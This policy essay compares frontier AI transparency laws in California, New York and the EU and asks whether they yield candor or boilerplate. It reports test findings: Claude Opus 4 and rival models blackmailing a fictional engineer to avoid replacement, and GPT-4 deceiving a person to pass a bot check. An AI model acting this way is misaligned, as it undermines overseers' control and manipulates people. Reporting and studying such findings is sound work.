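# Whether Mandated Frontier AI Transparency Produces Candor or Compliance Boilerplate

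## What the laws require developers to disclose

Frontier AI transparency laws require companies that train the most capable AI models to document how they manage severe risks and to publish those documents or file them with a government office. Three sets of rules matter most at the end of 2026. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers of general-purpose AI models can show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act by following a voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025.

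Developers know far more about their models than anyone else does, and a duty to disclose narrows that gap only if the disclosures are informative. Companies might report what they found, including bad news, or they might have lawyers draft the least informative text that satisfies the statute. Which outcome a mandate tends to produce depends partly on exactly what each law requires.

Candor, in this context, is disclosure that is specific, that outsiders can check, and that includes findings which count against the company. Boilerplate is generic text that meets the legal duty, could appear unchanged in a competitor's document, and tells the reader little. Suppose a developer tests whether its new model could help someone grow a dangerous virus. Here are two invented ways of reporting the same result:

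> We rigorously tested the model across biological risk domains and concluded that, with appropriate safeguards, it does not pose an unacceptable risk.

> With safeguards off, the model answered 61 of 100 laboratory troubleshooting questions correctly, compared with 44 for the virologists we hired. That exceeded our threshold of 50 for extra protection, so we added a filter. Two of seven outside testers later got past it.

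The version with numbers gives an outsider something to rerun and discloses that the filter failed twice. The version about rigorous testing would fit any developer's report on any model. Still, it is hard to call it a lie, which matters because the laws punish false statements but do much less about empty ones.

### From SB 1047 to a disclosure law

California's legislature first passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers to submit safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable for harm, and to be able to shut their models off, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense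 of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he wanted rules based on firmer evidence.

That month Newsom asked three academic leaders to prepare a report on how the state should proceed. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) appeared on 17 June 2025 and took no position on any bill. It recommended a "trust but verify" approach in which developers publish information about their systems, whistleblowers and outside evaluators get legal protection, and a reporting system collects harms that show up after release.

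Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto. Its legislative findings cite the working group's principles, but the Act relies more on trusting developers than on verifying what they say. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called the bill "much narrower than its predecessor" and described its approach as very light-touch, using transparency to keep developers safe and accountable. The Act protects whistleblowers, but it does not require developers to give outside evaluators access to their models. A developer only has to describe its approach to using third parties and, when it releases a model, the extent of their involvement, which can lawfully be none.

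### SB 53, duty by duty

The Act covers "frontier developers", defined in the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties that could produce informative disclosures apply only to large developers.

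The duties concern only catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The Act does not cover bias, privacy or everyday fraud.

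A large developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a "frontier AI framework", the Act's term for a standing document on how the developer manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a capability becomes dangerous, the mitigations that follow, the review before a release, the security of unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), and the risks of using a model inside the company. The developer must describe how it "approaches" each topic, but the Act sets no threshold and names no test. On a plain reading, a developer could satisfy this duty by accurately describing a weak approach.

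A developer that breaks its own framework violates the statute, so the Attorney General can sue it for breaking pledges that were once voluntary.

**Changes to the framework.** Developers must review their framework at least once a year. If they make a material change, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of the change. The Act does not define "material" or specify how detailed the justification must be, and it does not stop developers from weakening their commitments.

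Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller developers must give a website, a way to contact them, the release date, the model's languages and types of output, its intended uses, and any restrictions on those uses. Their reports could meet these requirements without mentioning danger. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent of third-party involvement, and the other steps they took to follow their framework. They may include all this in a system card, the report on capabilities, tests and safeguards that developers were already publishing with their models.

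The Act sets no standard form or minimum content for summaries of results, although the legislature's own findings describe existing disclosure as uneven and call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". Either of the invented sentences about the virus test could therefore plausibly comply. The Act encourages developers to match industry best practice but expressly does not require it.

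Two further gaps concern when the duty to report arises. "Deploy" means making a model available to a third party, so a model used only by the company's own staff never requires a report. Each developer's framework also explains how that developer decides when a modified model has changed enough to need a new report, which gives the company considerable influence over when it must report.

Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they specify. These summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law.

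**Incident reports.** All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report gives the date, a short plain description, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use.

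The definition of a reportable incident is narrow. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass, a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and unauthorised access to model weights that results in death or bodily injury. Theft of a leading model's weights is therefore not reportable if nobody is hurt. (The whistleblower part of the same Act uses a wider definition, which adds damage to property.) The incident definition also covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, even if nobody is injured. That behaviour must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially increased catastrophic risk. This provision probably requires the most judgment from the developer, who decides whether the increase was material.

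The public does not see the reports. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must give the legislature and the governor an anonymised, aggregated account of incidents each year.

Developers may redact published documents when necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without defeating the purpose of the redaction, and keep the full text for five years.

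No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. Large developers are also barred from making such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. The wording is not limited to the mandatory documents, so it seems to cover blog posts and interviews too. A statement is exempt if it was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. This protects an honest estimate that later proves wrong, provided it was reasonable when made, but not a sincere statement made carelessly. Because the ban applies only to statements, saying little is safer, although a half-truth could still mislead.

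**Penalties.** Only the Attorney General can sue, and the fine is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Large developers can be fined for failing to publish or send a required document, making a banned statement, failing to report an incident, or breaking their own framework. The penalty clause doesn't cover smaller frontier developers, so they have duties but no matching fine. For a company just over the revenue threshold for large developers, the maximum fine per violation is 0.2% of annual revenue.

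### New York: nearly the same text, with a regulator

New York's legislature passed its own, more demanding bill in 2025. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, she objected in her memorandum to "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Her first proposal in the negotiations had been nearly a copy of SB 53, but legislators negotiated some stronger measures back in, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). She signed the resulting amendments on 27 March 2026.

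Most of the amended RAISE Act therefore matches California's law: the definitions of frontier developer and catastrophic risk, the ten framework topics, the transparency report, the redaction rules, and the ban on misleading statements with its good-faith exception. The required frameworks and transparency reports are nearly identical, and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls them identical. However, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the amending bill, requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, while California requires only that it "describes" how the developer "approaches" each one. A developer with a thin framework would have a harder time defending it in New York.

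New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, counted from when they determine that one has occurred or learn enough to reasonably believe so. It defines an incident the same way California does, so its law requires faster reporting but doesn't cover more kinds of incidents. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the original bill. The law has no whistleblower protections. Both states let developers follow an equivalent federal incident-reporting rule instead, if the state designates one, but New York also requires copies of the federal reports, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes.

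Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, renew it every two years, and pay a share of the office's costs. The statement covers ownership, addresses and contacts, not risk. The penalty for operating without one is $1,000 a day.

The office matters more than any of this to whether disclosures become boilerplate. It can write rules to implement the Act, and it may consider further reporting or publication requirements, including information after an incident and the delivery of frameworks to the office. For instance, it might specify what a summary of test results has to contain. SB 53 gives no California agency a comparable power over the content of disclosures. California's Department of Technology recommends updates to the definitions each year, and the legislature would have to act on them. Developers in New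 York also need the office's agreement to depart from the quarterly schedule for internal-risk summaries, while in California they may set a different schedule themselves. Until the office uses its powers, though, developers could publish the same documents in both states.

### The EU Code: more detail, fewer readers

The European rules work differently because officials are the main readers of what developers disclose. The AI Act imposes the legal duties, and the Code is a voluntary way to show compliance with them. Companies that don't sign must prove compliance by other means. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which applies to the few most advanced models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the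 Code of Practice* (2025), the legal duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had enforcement powers that include requesting information, demanding access to a model and having it recalled.

The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) also calls for a framework, and requires more in it than either state does. The framework must justify the company's criteria for deciding that a risk is acceptable, estimate when the company expects to build a model that crosses its next risk tier, and give the assumptions behind that estimate. Each update must include a changelog that explains how and why the text changed. At least once a year after release, signatories must assess whether they have followed the framework, and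 note and explain any instances where they did not.

The larger contrast is in what developers report about a particular model. Before release, a signatory prepares a "Model Report" for the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these models. It contains:

- a detailed justification of why the model's risks are acceptable, and the conditions under which that justification would stop holding
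- all evaluation results relevant to understanding those risks, with an account of how the company ran and scored the tests
- at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
- the known limitations of the safeguards
- any available reports from independent external evaluators, or an explanation of why none took part.

The sentence about rigorous testing could not satisfy these requirements. Random samples are especially useful because the developer cannot pick the flattering ones and the official can compare them with the developer's interpretation of the results. The developer must give the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the market, with no redactions except those required by national security law. If the office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer may send the full report up to 15 business days late,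 provided it supplies an interim report immediately.

Signatories have to publish very little of this. They need to publish summarised versions of the framework and the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and they may leave out sensitive commercial information. They don't have to publish any report for a model that meets the Code's test for being as safe as an existing reference model.

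In Europe, the Code's incident reporting rules cover more than those of the American states and set shorter deadlines. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. It must report the theft of model weights within five days, even in cases that California would not count. It must also file follow-up reports until the incident is resolved, and a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days after that. Unlike either state law, the Code provides that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This is a modest attempt to make candor less risky, though it would not necessarily protect a company in a lawsuit elsewhere.

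### Promises, findings and events

The documents these laws require contain three kinds of information. A framework contains a developer's promises about its future conduct. A transparency report or Model Report gives the developer's findings from testing one model. An incident report describes an event that happened on a particular date. The table sorts the duties by these three kinds of information.

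| Duty | What it yields | Who reads it in California and New York | Who reads it under the EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Promise | The public, with permitted redactions | AI Office, unredacted; the public in summary, if necessary |
| Explanation of a changed framework | Promise, revised | The public, within 30 days | AI Office, in a changelog |
| Report on a released model | Finding | The public, in summary | AI Office, in full; the public in summary, if necessary |
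| Risk from internal use | Finding | State officials only, in summary | AI Office, as part of the Model Report |
| Incident report | Event | Officials only; later, anonymised totals | AI Office and national authorities |

Promises are the easiest disclosures to fill with boilerplate. If a developer pledges to apply "appropriate" safeguards, no later fact will clearly show that it broke the pledge. Events are much harder to describe vaguely once reported, because they have dates and often other witnesses. Developers have more room for evasion earlier, when they decide whether an event meets the law's definition of a reportable one. Findings fall in between, because the developer has real numbers but chooses how many to disclose.

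The American statutes leave that choice mostly to the developer and require the result to be published. The Code takes away much of the choice and requires developers to send the result to an office that must keep it confidential. An official with the full test data can ask the company difficult follow-up questions, but a researcher comparing two developers needs public results, and the only ones the three regimes guarantee are the summaries required by California and New York.

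## The case that a legal floor makes candor safer

A developer that publishes an embarrassing test result while its competitors publish nothing can look like the most dangerous company in the industry, even if its models are no worse than theirs. The hopeful case for SB 53 and the RAISE Act is that if the law sets a minimum of disclosure for all competitors (a "level floor"), no company stands out for admitting what the others must also admit.

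### What the law's supporters said

California's legislators complained mainly that developers' safety reporting was inconsistent. In SB 53's findings, reproduced by AGORA, they credited the major developers with making published safety frameworks an industry best practice, but wrote that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee said that reports published with models vary so much in depth that they can create a "false impression" that some models are inherently safer than others. It also pointed to the tobacco companies, which hid what they knew about smoking and lung cancer.

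Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, announced its transparency duties in a July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, which promised to turn voluntary commitments into law "to establish a level playing field". Wiener's own remarks were more general. In July he spoke of "trust, fairness, and accountability", and on signing day of "commonsense guardrails to understand and reduce risk", as quoted in the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). Neither the press release nor his remarks explain why a level playing field would make a company more honest.

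Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, came closer to an explanation when it endorsed the bill three weeks before Newsom signed it. Anthropic (2025) argued that competition wears down voluntary disclosure, so that without the law developers "could face growing incentives to dial back their own safety and disclosure programs". The law would let them keep competing while "disclosure is mandatory, not optional". When it published its compliance document shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic added that commitments now "can't be abandoned quietly" as models improve or competition intensifies. The word "quietly" matters because SB 53 makes retreat public but doesn't forbid it.

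Anthropic had an interest in the bill. It already published a framework and long system cards, so the law would add little to its work while requiring similar work from its rivals. That doesn't refute the argument, since a company that already discloses is the one that should gain when others have to follow. Anthropic also wanted the bill to go further and require developers to give more detail about their tests. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* described the law as putting companies on a more equal footing by codifying what major companies already claimed to do, but left open whether the reports would drift toward boilerplate.

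### What candor cost Anthropic in May 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with a 120-page *System Card* (2025). It included, for the first time, a detailed alignment assessment, which tested whether the model pursued aims its developer did not intend. In one test, the model worked inside a fictional company and read emails revealing that the company planned to replace it and that the engineer behind the decision was having an affair. Testers prompted it to consider the long-term consequences of its situation, and it frequently threatened to expose the affair if the engineer went ahead. Anthropic had designed the scenario to force a choice between accepting replacement and resorting to manipulation.

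The card also included notes from Apollo Research, an outside testing group that had recommended against releasing an early version of the model. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) reported the test, the recommendation, and Anthropic's reply that the released model was safe after fixes.

*When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* (Goldman, 2025), a Fortune newsletter, praised Anthropic's openness and asked whether the backlash would discourage others from being as open. Much of the anger on social media was about a different test, in which the model reported its users to the authorities for unethical conduct. Some people said the results made users distrust both the model and Anthropic.

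Competitors had disclosed less that spring. Google published the card for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model, and a governance expert called it "meager". OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a card, saying the model was not "frontier". Both companies drew criticism for this, but OpenAI had published no card for GPT-4.1 from which journalists could draw a blackmail story.

A month later Anthropic published the results of a blackmail test on other companies' models as well as its own. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 95%, GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. GPT-4.1, the model without a card, had much the same problem, but the headlines in May were about Claude because Anthropic had tested for the behavior and published the results.

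This first-mover penalty is the bad publicity, lost customers or legal attention that a developer faces for disclosing unflattering findings while its rivals stay silent. The Opus 4 episode is good evidence of bad publicity but weaker evidence of lost customers or legal attention, since Goldman described distrust on social media, not cancelled contracts. The backlash also did not cause the lapses at Google and OpenAI, which happened before it. The worry that rivals would disclose even less was a prediction.

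The committee's analysis of SB 53 suggests another way candor can hurt a company. Its evidence that models might escape human control included the blackmail test from Anthropic's system card and an episode from OpenAI's GPT-4 card, in which the model pretended to have impaired vision so that a person would solve a puzzle meant to block bots. By publishing these findings, the companies gave lawmakers examples to support regulating them. Anthropic supported the bill and may not have minded, but a developer that opposed regulation could conclude that it should not publish such findings.

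### Why silence should give a company away

An old argument in economics is that none of this should happen, because buyers should treat silence as bad news. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller of boxes that might hold anywhere from zero to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and cannot lie, but may say nothing or be vague. A buyer who hears "at least six" should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and earned more. By the same reasoning, a buyer who hears nothing should conclude that the box is empty.

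Economists call this process unraveling. Sellers with 100 apples in a box label it, so buyers infer that an unlabeled box holds 99 or fewer. Sellers with 99 then have a reason to label theirs, and so on down until only the empty boxes are unlabeled. Grossman showed that this happens even when the seller is a monopolist whom buyers have never dealt with. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who may withhold facts but not falsify them. The buyer adopts "extreme skepticism" and assumes that anything withheld is very unfavorable, so the salesman's best response is to disclose everything.

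Grossman distinguished laws against lying from laws that require particular disclosures. If unraveling works, the second kind adds nothing to the first. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, and the argument implies that customers should have presumed the worst about every test the card would have covered, and that OpenAI should have hurried to publish one. It also implies that California could have enacted its ban on misleading statements without the duty to report.

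However, unraveling requires that buyers can easily check a statement once they have the product, as they can with a diamond's weight. Grossman contrasted this with a doctor who says "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", a claim nobody can verify because it isn't detailed enough. A developer's assurance that it tested a model rigorously is much more like the doctor's claim.

### Why companies stay silent anyway

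Robert Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) shows that a cost of disclosing is enough to stop the unraveling partway. As an invented example, suppose buyers pay $1 for each apple they expect, every number from zero to 100 is equally likely, and publishing the count costs the seller $10. A seller with 20 apples nets $10 by publishing. If every seller with fewer than 20 keeps quiet, a box with no published count holds 10 apples on average and also sells for $10. So sellers with more than 20 apples publish, and those with fewer keep quiet. Buyers still pay less for a box with no published count, but they can no longer conclude that it is empty.

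Disclosure can harm AI developers by giving useful information to competitors or attackers. In a letter objecting to SB 53, excerpted by the California Legislature (2025), three trade associations warned that sensitive filings could reach criminals or foreign adversaries. They objected even to explaining redactions. Disclosure can also harm developers when alarming headlines do more damage than the finding warrants.

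Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) gives another reason sellers may stay silent, which applies even when publishing is free. Buyers may not know whether a silent seller has any information to disclose, whereas Milgrom's proof had assumed that they can detect withholding. In the apple market, suppose publishing is free but half the sellers have never counted their apples. A silent box then sells for about $41, and every seller who has counted fewer apples than that stays silent, because buyers can't tell them apart from sellers who never counted.

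Dye's obstacle probably fits frontier AI best. In May 2025 outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI or Google had run anything like the blackmail test, and Anthropic itself had never before published such a detailed alignment assessment. Silence from a rival could mean a terrible result, a good one or no test. A reporting duty helps because a reader can compare a developer's framework with its report on each new model and notice if a promised assessment is missing. But the duty also gives developers a reason not to promise awkward tests.

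Readers also have limited attention. In a variant of Milgrom's model, the buyer can absorb only a few of the salesman's facts, and the salesman reports the most favorable ones. System cards run to a hundred pages or more, and few customers read them. Goldman quoted the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who said that people like him, who need this information to follow the technology's risks, are "a minority in the world". If most customers never notice a missing card, the developer loses little by not publishing one.

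### Findings that carry over to rivals

Even a developer willing to bear the cost of candor may disclose too little, because some of the benefit goes to people judging other companies. *Forcing Firms to Talk* (Admati and Pfleiderer, 2000) models firms whose values move together, so investors who learn about one firm also learn about the others. Each firm bears the full cost of its own disclosure but ignores what it teaches investors about other firms. Voluntary disclosure is therefore often worse for society than coordinated disclosure. A required minimum sometimes improves the outcome, but it can also force firms to produce information that isn't worth its cost.

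The blackmail results fit this model closely. Five models from five companies all resorted to blackmail about 80% of the time or more, so a careful account of one is substantial evidence about the other four. Anthropic bore the burden of providing that evidence in May, and customers across the industry could have learned from it.

One lab's openness may not be enough to make others more open. Before the Opus 4 launch, Anthropic's Michael Gerstenhaber told Goldman that the company wanted to put pressure on all the labs, in a "race to the top". *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) studies several parties who each try to persuade the same audience. Under some conditions, one party's openness encourages the others to disclose more when concealment is costly, but leads them to disclose less when disclosure is costly. These parties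 are not competing AI companies, but the result suggests that a fine for silence could do more than a good example, because it would make concealment costly.

### A game with two developers

A small game with invented payoffs shows what a legal duty can and can't do. Two developers each hold an unflattering finding and must decide whether to publish it without knowing the other's choice. The table gives one developer's payoffs.

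| | Rival discloses | Rival stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **Discloses** | +2 | −5 |
| **Stays silent** | 0 | 0 |

The −5 is the first-mover penalty. The +2 assumes that when both publish, readers compare like with like and trust both companies somewhat more.

An outcome is stable, or a Nash equilibrium, if neither developer would gain by changing its choice alone. If both are silent, each gets 0, and a developer that broke ranks would get −5, so both stay silent. If both disclose, each gets 2, and a developer that went quiet would fall to 0, so both go on disclosing. Both developers prefer the second outcome but can be stuck in the first. To risk publishing, a developer must put the chance that its rival will publish too at more than five in seven, or about 71%. (That is the point at which the expected gain, 2*p* − 5(1 − *p*), rises above zero.)

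A binding duty to disclose rules out silence, leaving only the outcome in which both parties disclose. Once established, it needs little policing because, as with a rule about which side of the road to drive on, neither party wants to deviate when it expects the other to comply.

If each developer instead gets −1 when both disclose, disclosing together is still better than disclosing alone. But silence is now each developer's better choice whatever its rival does, and both are better off if neither discloses. A legal duty to disclose doesn't change this unless the state enforces it. Deterrence depends on the expected fine, which is the amount multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If the expected fine is above 1, a developer does better to comply when its rival complies. Between 1 and 5, joint silence is also stable, because a developer that expects its rival to break the law would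 rather risk the fine than be the only one to disclose. Only an expected fine above 5 rules out joint silence. If the state fines one violation in four, the fine itself has to exceed 4 to make joint compliance stable and 20 to rule out joint silence.

California moved the other way while amending SB 53. According to the committee, late changes cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed independent audits that would have begun in 2030. Removing the audits probably lowered the chance of detecting violations. These cuts matter little if the true payoff is close to +2, but a great deal if it is close to −1.

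Coverage of Anthropic's June results hints at which is closer. Fortune (2025) reported that the behavior was "not unique to Claude Opus 4 but typical across top models", so sharing the finding spread the blame. But the article still listed each company's model beside its blackmail rate, which is not good publicity. For findings this lurid, −1 seems the better guess. For duller ones, such as a score on a biology test that triggered an extra safeguard, +2 is plausible.

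### What should follow if the view is right

If the floor works and binds the competitors that matter, the laggards should improve first. A large developer could not legally release a model without a card, as happened with GPT-4.1, unless the model fell below the compute threshold or counted as a minor modification. Publishing a card weeks late would also be a violation. But companies that only wanted to avoid fines would publish on time too, so punctuality can't show that candor has become safer. Better evidence would be laggards' reports becoming more specific, with numbers and accounts of failed safeguards.

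If a legal floor makes candor safer, the companies that already disclosed the most should not start disclosing less. Without a penalty for standing out, Anthropic would have no reason to trim its system cards to the statutory minimum. If leading companies trim theirs anyway, they are treating the minimum as a target. SB 53 makes this retreat harder to spot than one would expect from Anthropic's phrase about quietly abandoning commitments, because developers must publish a justification for changing a framework but can make each new system card thinner without explaining why.

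Unflattering findings should also become routine. Several developers would report failures on similar tests in the same year, and journalists could compare them instead of covering a scandal at one company. This is most likely for biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, which the law names. It is less certain for the kind of finding that started the argument, such as a model blackmailing a fictional engineer. SB 53 treats extortion by a model as a catastrophic risk only on a vast scale, so a developer could probably leave such a result out of its report and still comply.

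## The case that mandates produce minimal, lawyered documents

The argument for a level floor depends on developers publishing something worth reading when they are required to publish. Critics think a legal duty can make documents less informative, because it changes what a company risks with each sentence it writes. The Midas Project (a watchdog group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, and researchers at Stanford Law School have each made part of this case. Legal scholars and sociologists made much of the same case decades earlier about hospitals, schools and loans.

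The argument is that companies under a mandate weaken promises once a court can enforce them, prefer vague statements because nobody can prove them false, treat the legal minimum as enough, and hand the drafting to lawyers.

### Promises shrink when they become enforceable

SB 53 binds a developer to whatever framework it writes (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), so a company that promises more takes on more legal risk. Suppose a developer voluntarily pledged to stop training if a model crossed a danger threshold. Breaking that pledge would have somewhat damaged its reputation. If the same pledge appears in its SB 53 framework, breaking it could also lead to a lawsuit. A promise to "consider appropriate measures, which may include a pause" would almost never create that risk.

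Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in November 2025 that a company could comply by writing, in effect, "we do essentially nothing to assess or mitigate these risks". The group also pointed out that the Act itself doesn't require a company to mitigate a catastrophic risk it has found in a model already on the market. Any such duty comes from what the company has written, which it can revise.

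Anthropic is the critics' main example. Gallagher writes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, published in The Midas Project's newsletter Model Republic, that Anthropic could have used its existing Responsible Scaling Policy to comply with SB 53. Instead, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework just before the law took effect. Gallagher describes this document as significantly thinner, with risk tiers that carry no binding mitigations. Anthropic's more detailed *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) remains outside the statute's framework duty and describes itself as a "voluntary framework".

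Anthropic says that much of the compliance document reflects practices it has followed for years. That can be true even if the document doesn't promise to continue them. SB 53's ban on misleading statements seems to cover the voluntary document too, but the ban applies to a promise that misled people when the company made it, not to one that the company later drops openly.

Strict promises can also distort findings. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, as saying the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Crossing a threshold would have forced a slowdown while competitors kept building. Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls under that pressure. Still, a company that expects a fine for breaking its promise has one more reason to conclude that its model stayed below the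 threshold.

### Nobody can disprove a vague sentence

In the invented virus test, the developer reported that its model answered 61 of 100 questions correctly. If the company's logs show 71, a whistleblower can use them to prove the published number false. No log could disprove the sentence "we rigorously tested the model". Under the states' bans on misleading statements, publishing the number therefore carries a legal risk that publishing the vague sentence doesn't. The good-faith exception reduces this risk, but a company relying on it may have to defend in court how careful it was.

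A company that calls a risk "unlikely" commits itself to little, because words for probability can cover a wide range of probabilities. *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2010), a critical survey by two law professors, cites research in which physicians took "likely" to mean anything from 25% to 75%.

Their survey also covers disclosers who followed the letter of a rule and told people almost nothing. When American health plans had to reveal how they paid their doctors, almost none mentioned that the payments might worsen doctors' behavior, and they more often said that the payments rewarded better care. European law requires each medicine package to include a leaflet that covers all adverse effects in terms patients can understand, yet 40% of the leaflets in a British study did not indicate how likely any of those effects was.

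In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), Ben-Shahar and Schneider concluded that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed", but they were writing mainly about consumers, who face far more disclosures than they could read. Their conclusion seems too strong for frontier AI, where a small number of researchers and journalists can read the reports on everyone else's behalf. Their argument about those who make the disclosures applies better to AI. An AI developer has at least as much reason as a health plan to put an awkward fact in a flattering light, and expert readers can't recover a number that the company never published.

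### The legal minimum becomes enough

Before 2026, a developer with a thin report had no legal standard to cite, and critics could compare the report with Anthropic's 120 pages. Now the developer can reply that it complies with the law. Compliance also gives customers, journalists and the company's board a simple, easily passed test of whether the developer has disclosed enough.

Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* rated SB 53 on ten principles, giving three ratings of "partial", five of "vague" and two of "absent". On transparency, it found plenty of disclosure but nothing to check whether readers understand it. It concluded that, overall, the law provides only "disclosure of intentions".

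These ratings depend heavily on the scoring method. In August 2025, Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025) gave an earlier version of the bill the maximum safety score of 5, with a formula that gave 40% of the weight to obligations using verbs like "shall" and "must". The bill later lost its independent audit requirement, which explains part of the difference. But a statute can also score well under this formula by using "shall" often, regardless of what it requires.

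The same minimum has spread. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers developments through June 2026, found that the most demanding state bills failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. In 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation had presented New York's RAISE bill as a better model because it required companies to adopt reasonable safeguards and avoid releases that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. The March 2026 amendment then brought New York "neatly into alignment with California", in the words of IAPP's *The New Frontier*. As a result, neither state requires fuller public reports that would embarrass a company for meeting only the other state's requirements.

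### Lawyers take over the drafting

Researchers know what a test found, and explaining it well earns them at least the respect of other researchers. A company's lawyers see that explanation as possible evidence. Once a document can lead to a fine, they have good reason to review every line, and nobody is likely to blame them for telling readers too little.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider argued that mechanical compliance is chronic when organizations disclose through agents. One unit of the University of Michigan's hospital used the same consent statement for all its procedures and gave it to patients just before the procedure began. A signed form can replace the conversation that informed consent law was meant to bring about between doctors and patients.

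In *Institutionalized Organizations*, the sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued more generally that organizations adopt many departments, policies and programs because society expects them, and gain legitimacy by doing so whether or not the work improves. To protect that legitimacy, they separate their official structure from daily practice, which Meyer and Rowan called "decoupling". Organizations do this by making goals vague, avoiding inspection and keeping performance data out of sight. Hospitals, for instance, promise to treat patients rather than cure them, and try to ignore information on cure rates. Meyer and Rowan expected decoupling most where outsiders find the output hard to judge, as with schools and research units. Safety testing at an AI company is also hard for outsiders to judge.

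SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. But a developer whose practice doesn't match its framework can comply by rewriting the framework, which is usually easier than changing the practice.

Bland documents don't prove that the safety work behind them is poor. Meyer and Rowan thought that staff in organizations whose formal structure differs from their daily work often act in good faith and make things work informally, and they took no position on whether society gains or loses overall. A company with a bland framework may test its models carefully, but outsiders can't tell whether it does.

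This mechanism is the hardest to document because outsiders rarely see who drafted what. The libertarian Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* suggests it might appear first in the regular summaries of internal risk that developers must send California even when nothing has changed. It warns that these summaries could become a "mere administrative formality". Compliance staff could probably reuse much of last quarter's text.

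### The first-mover penalty moves into the wording

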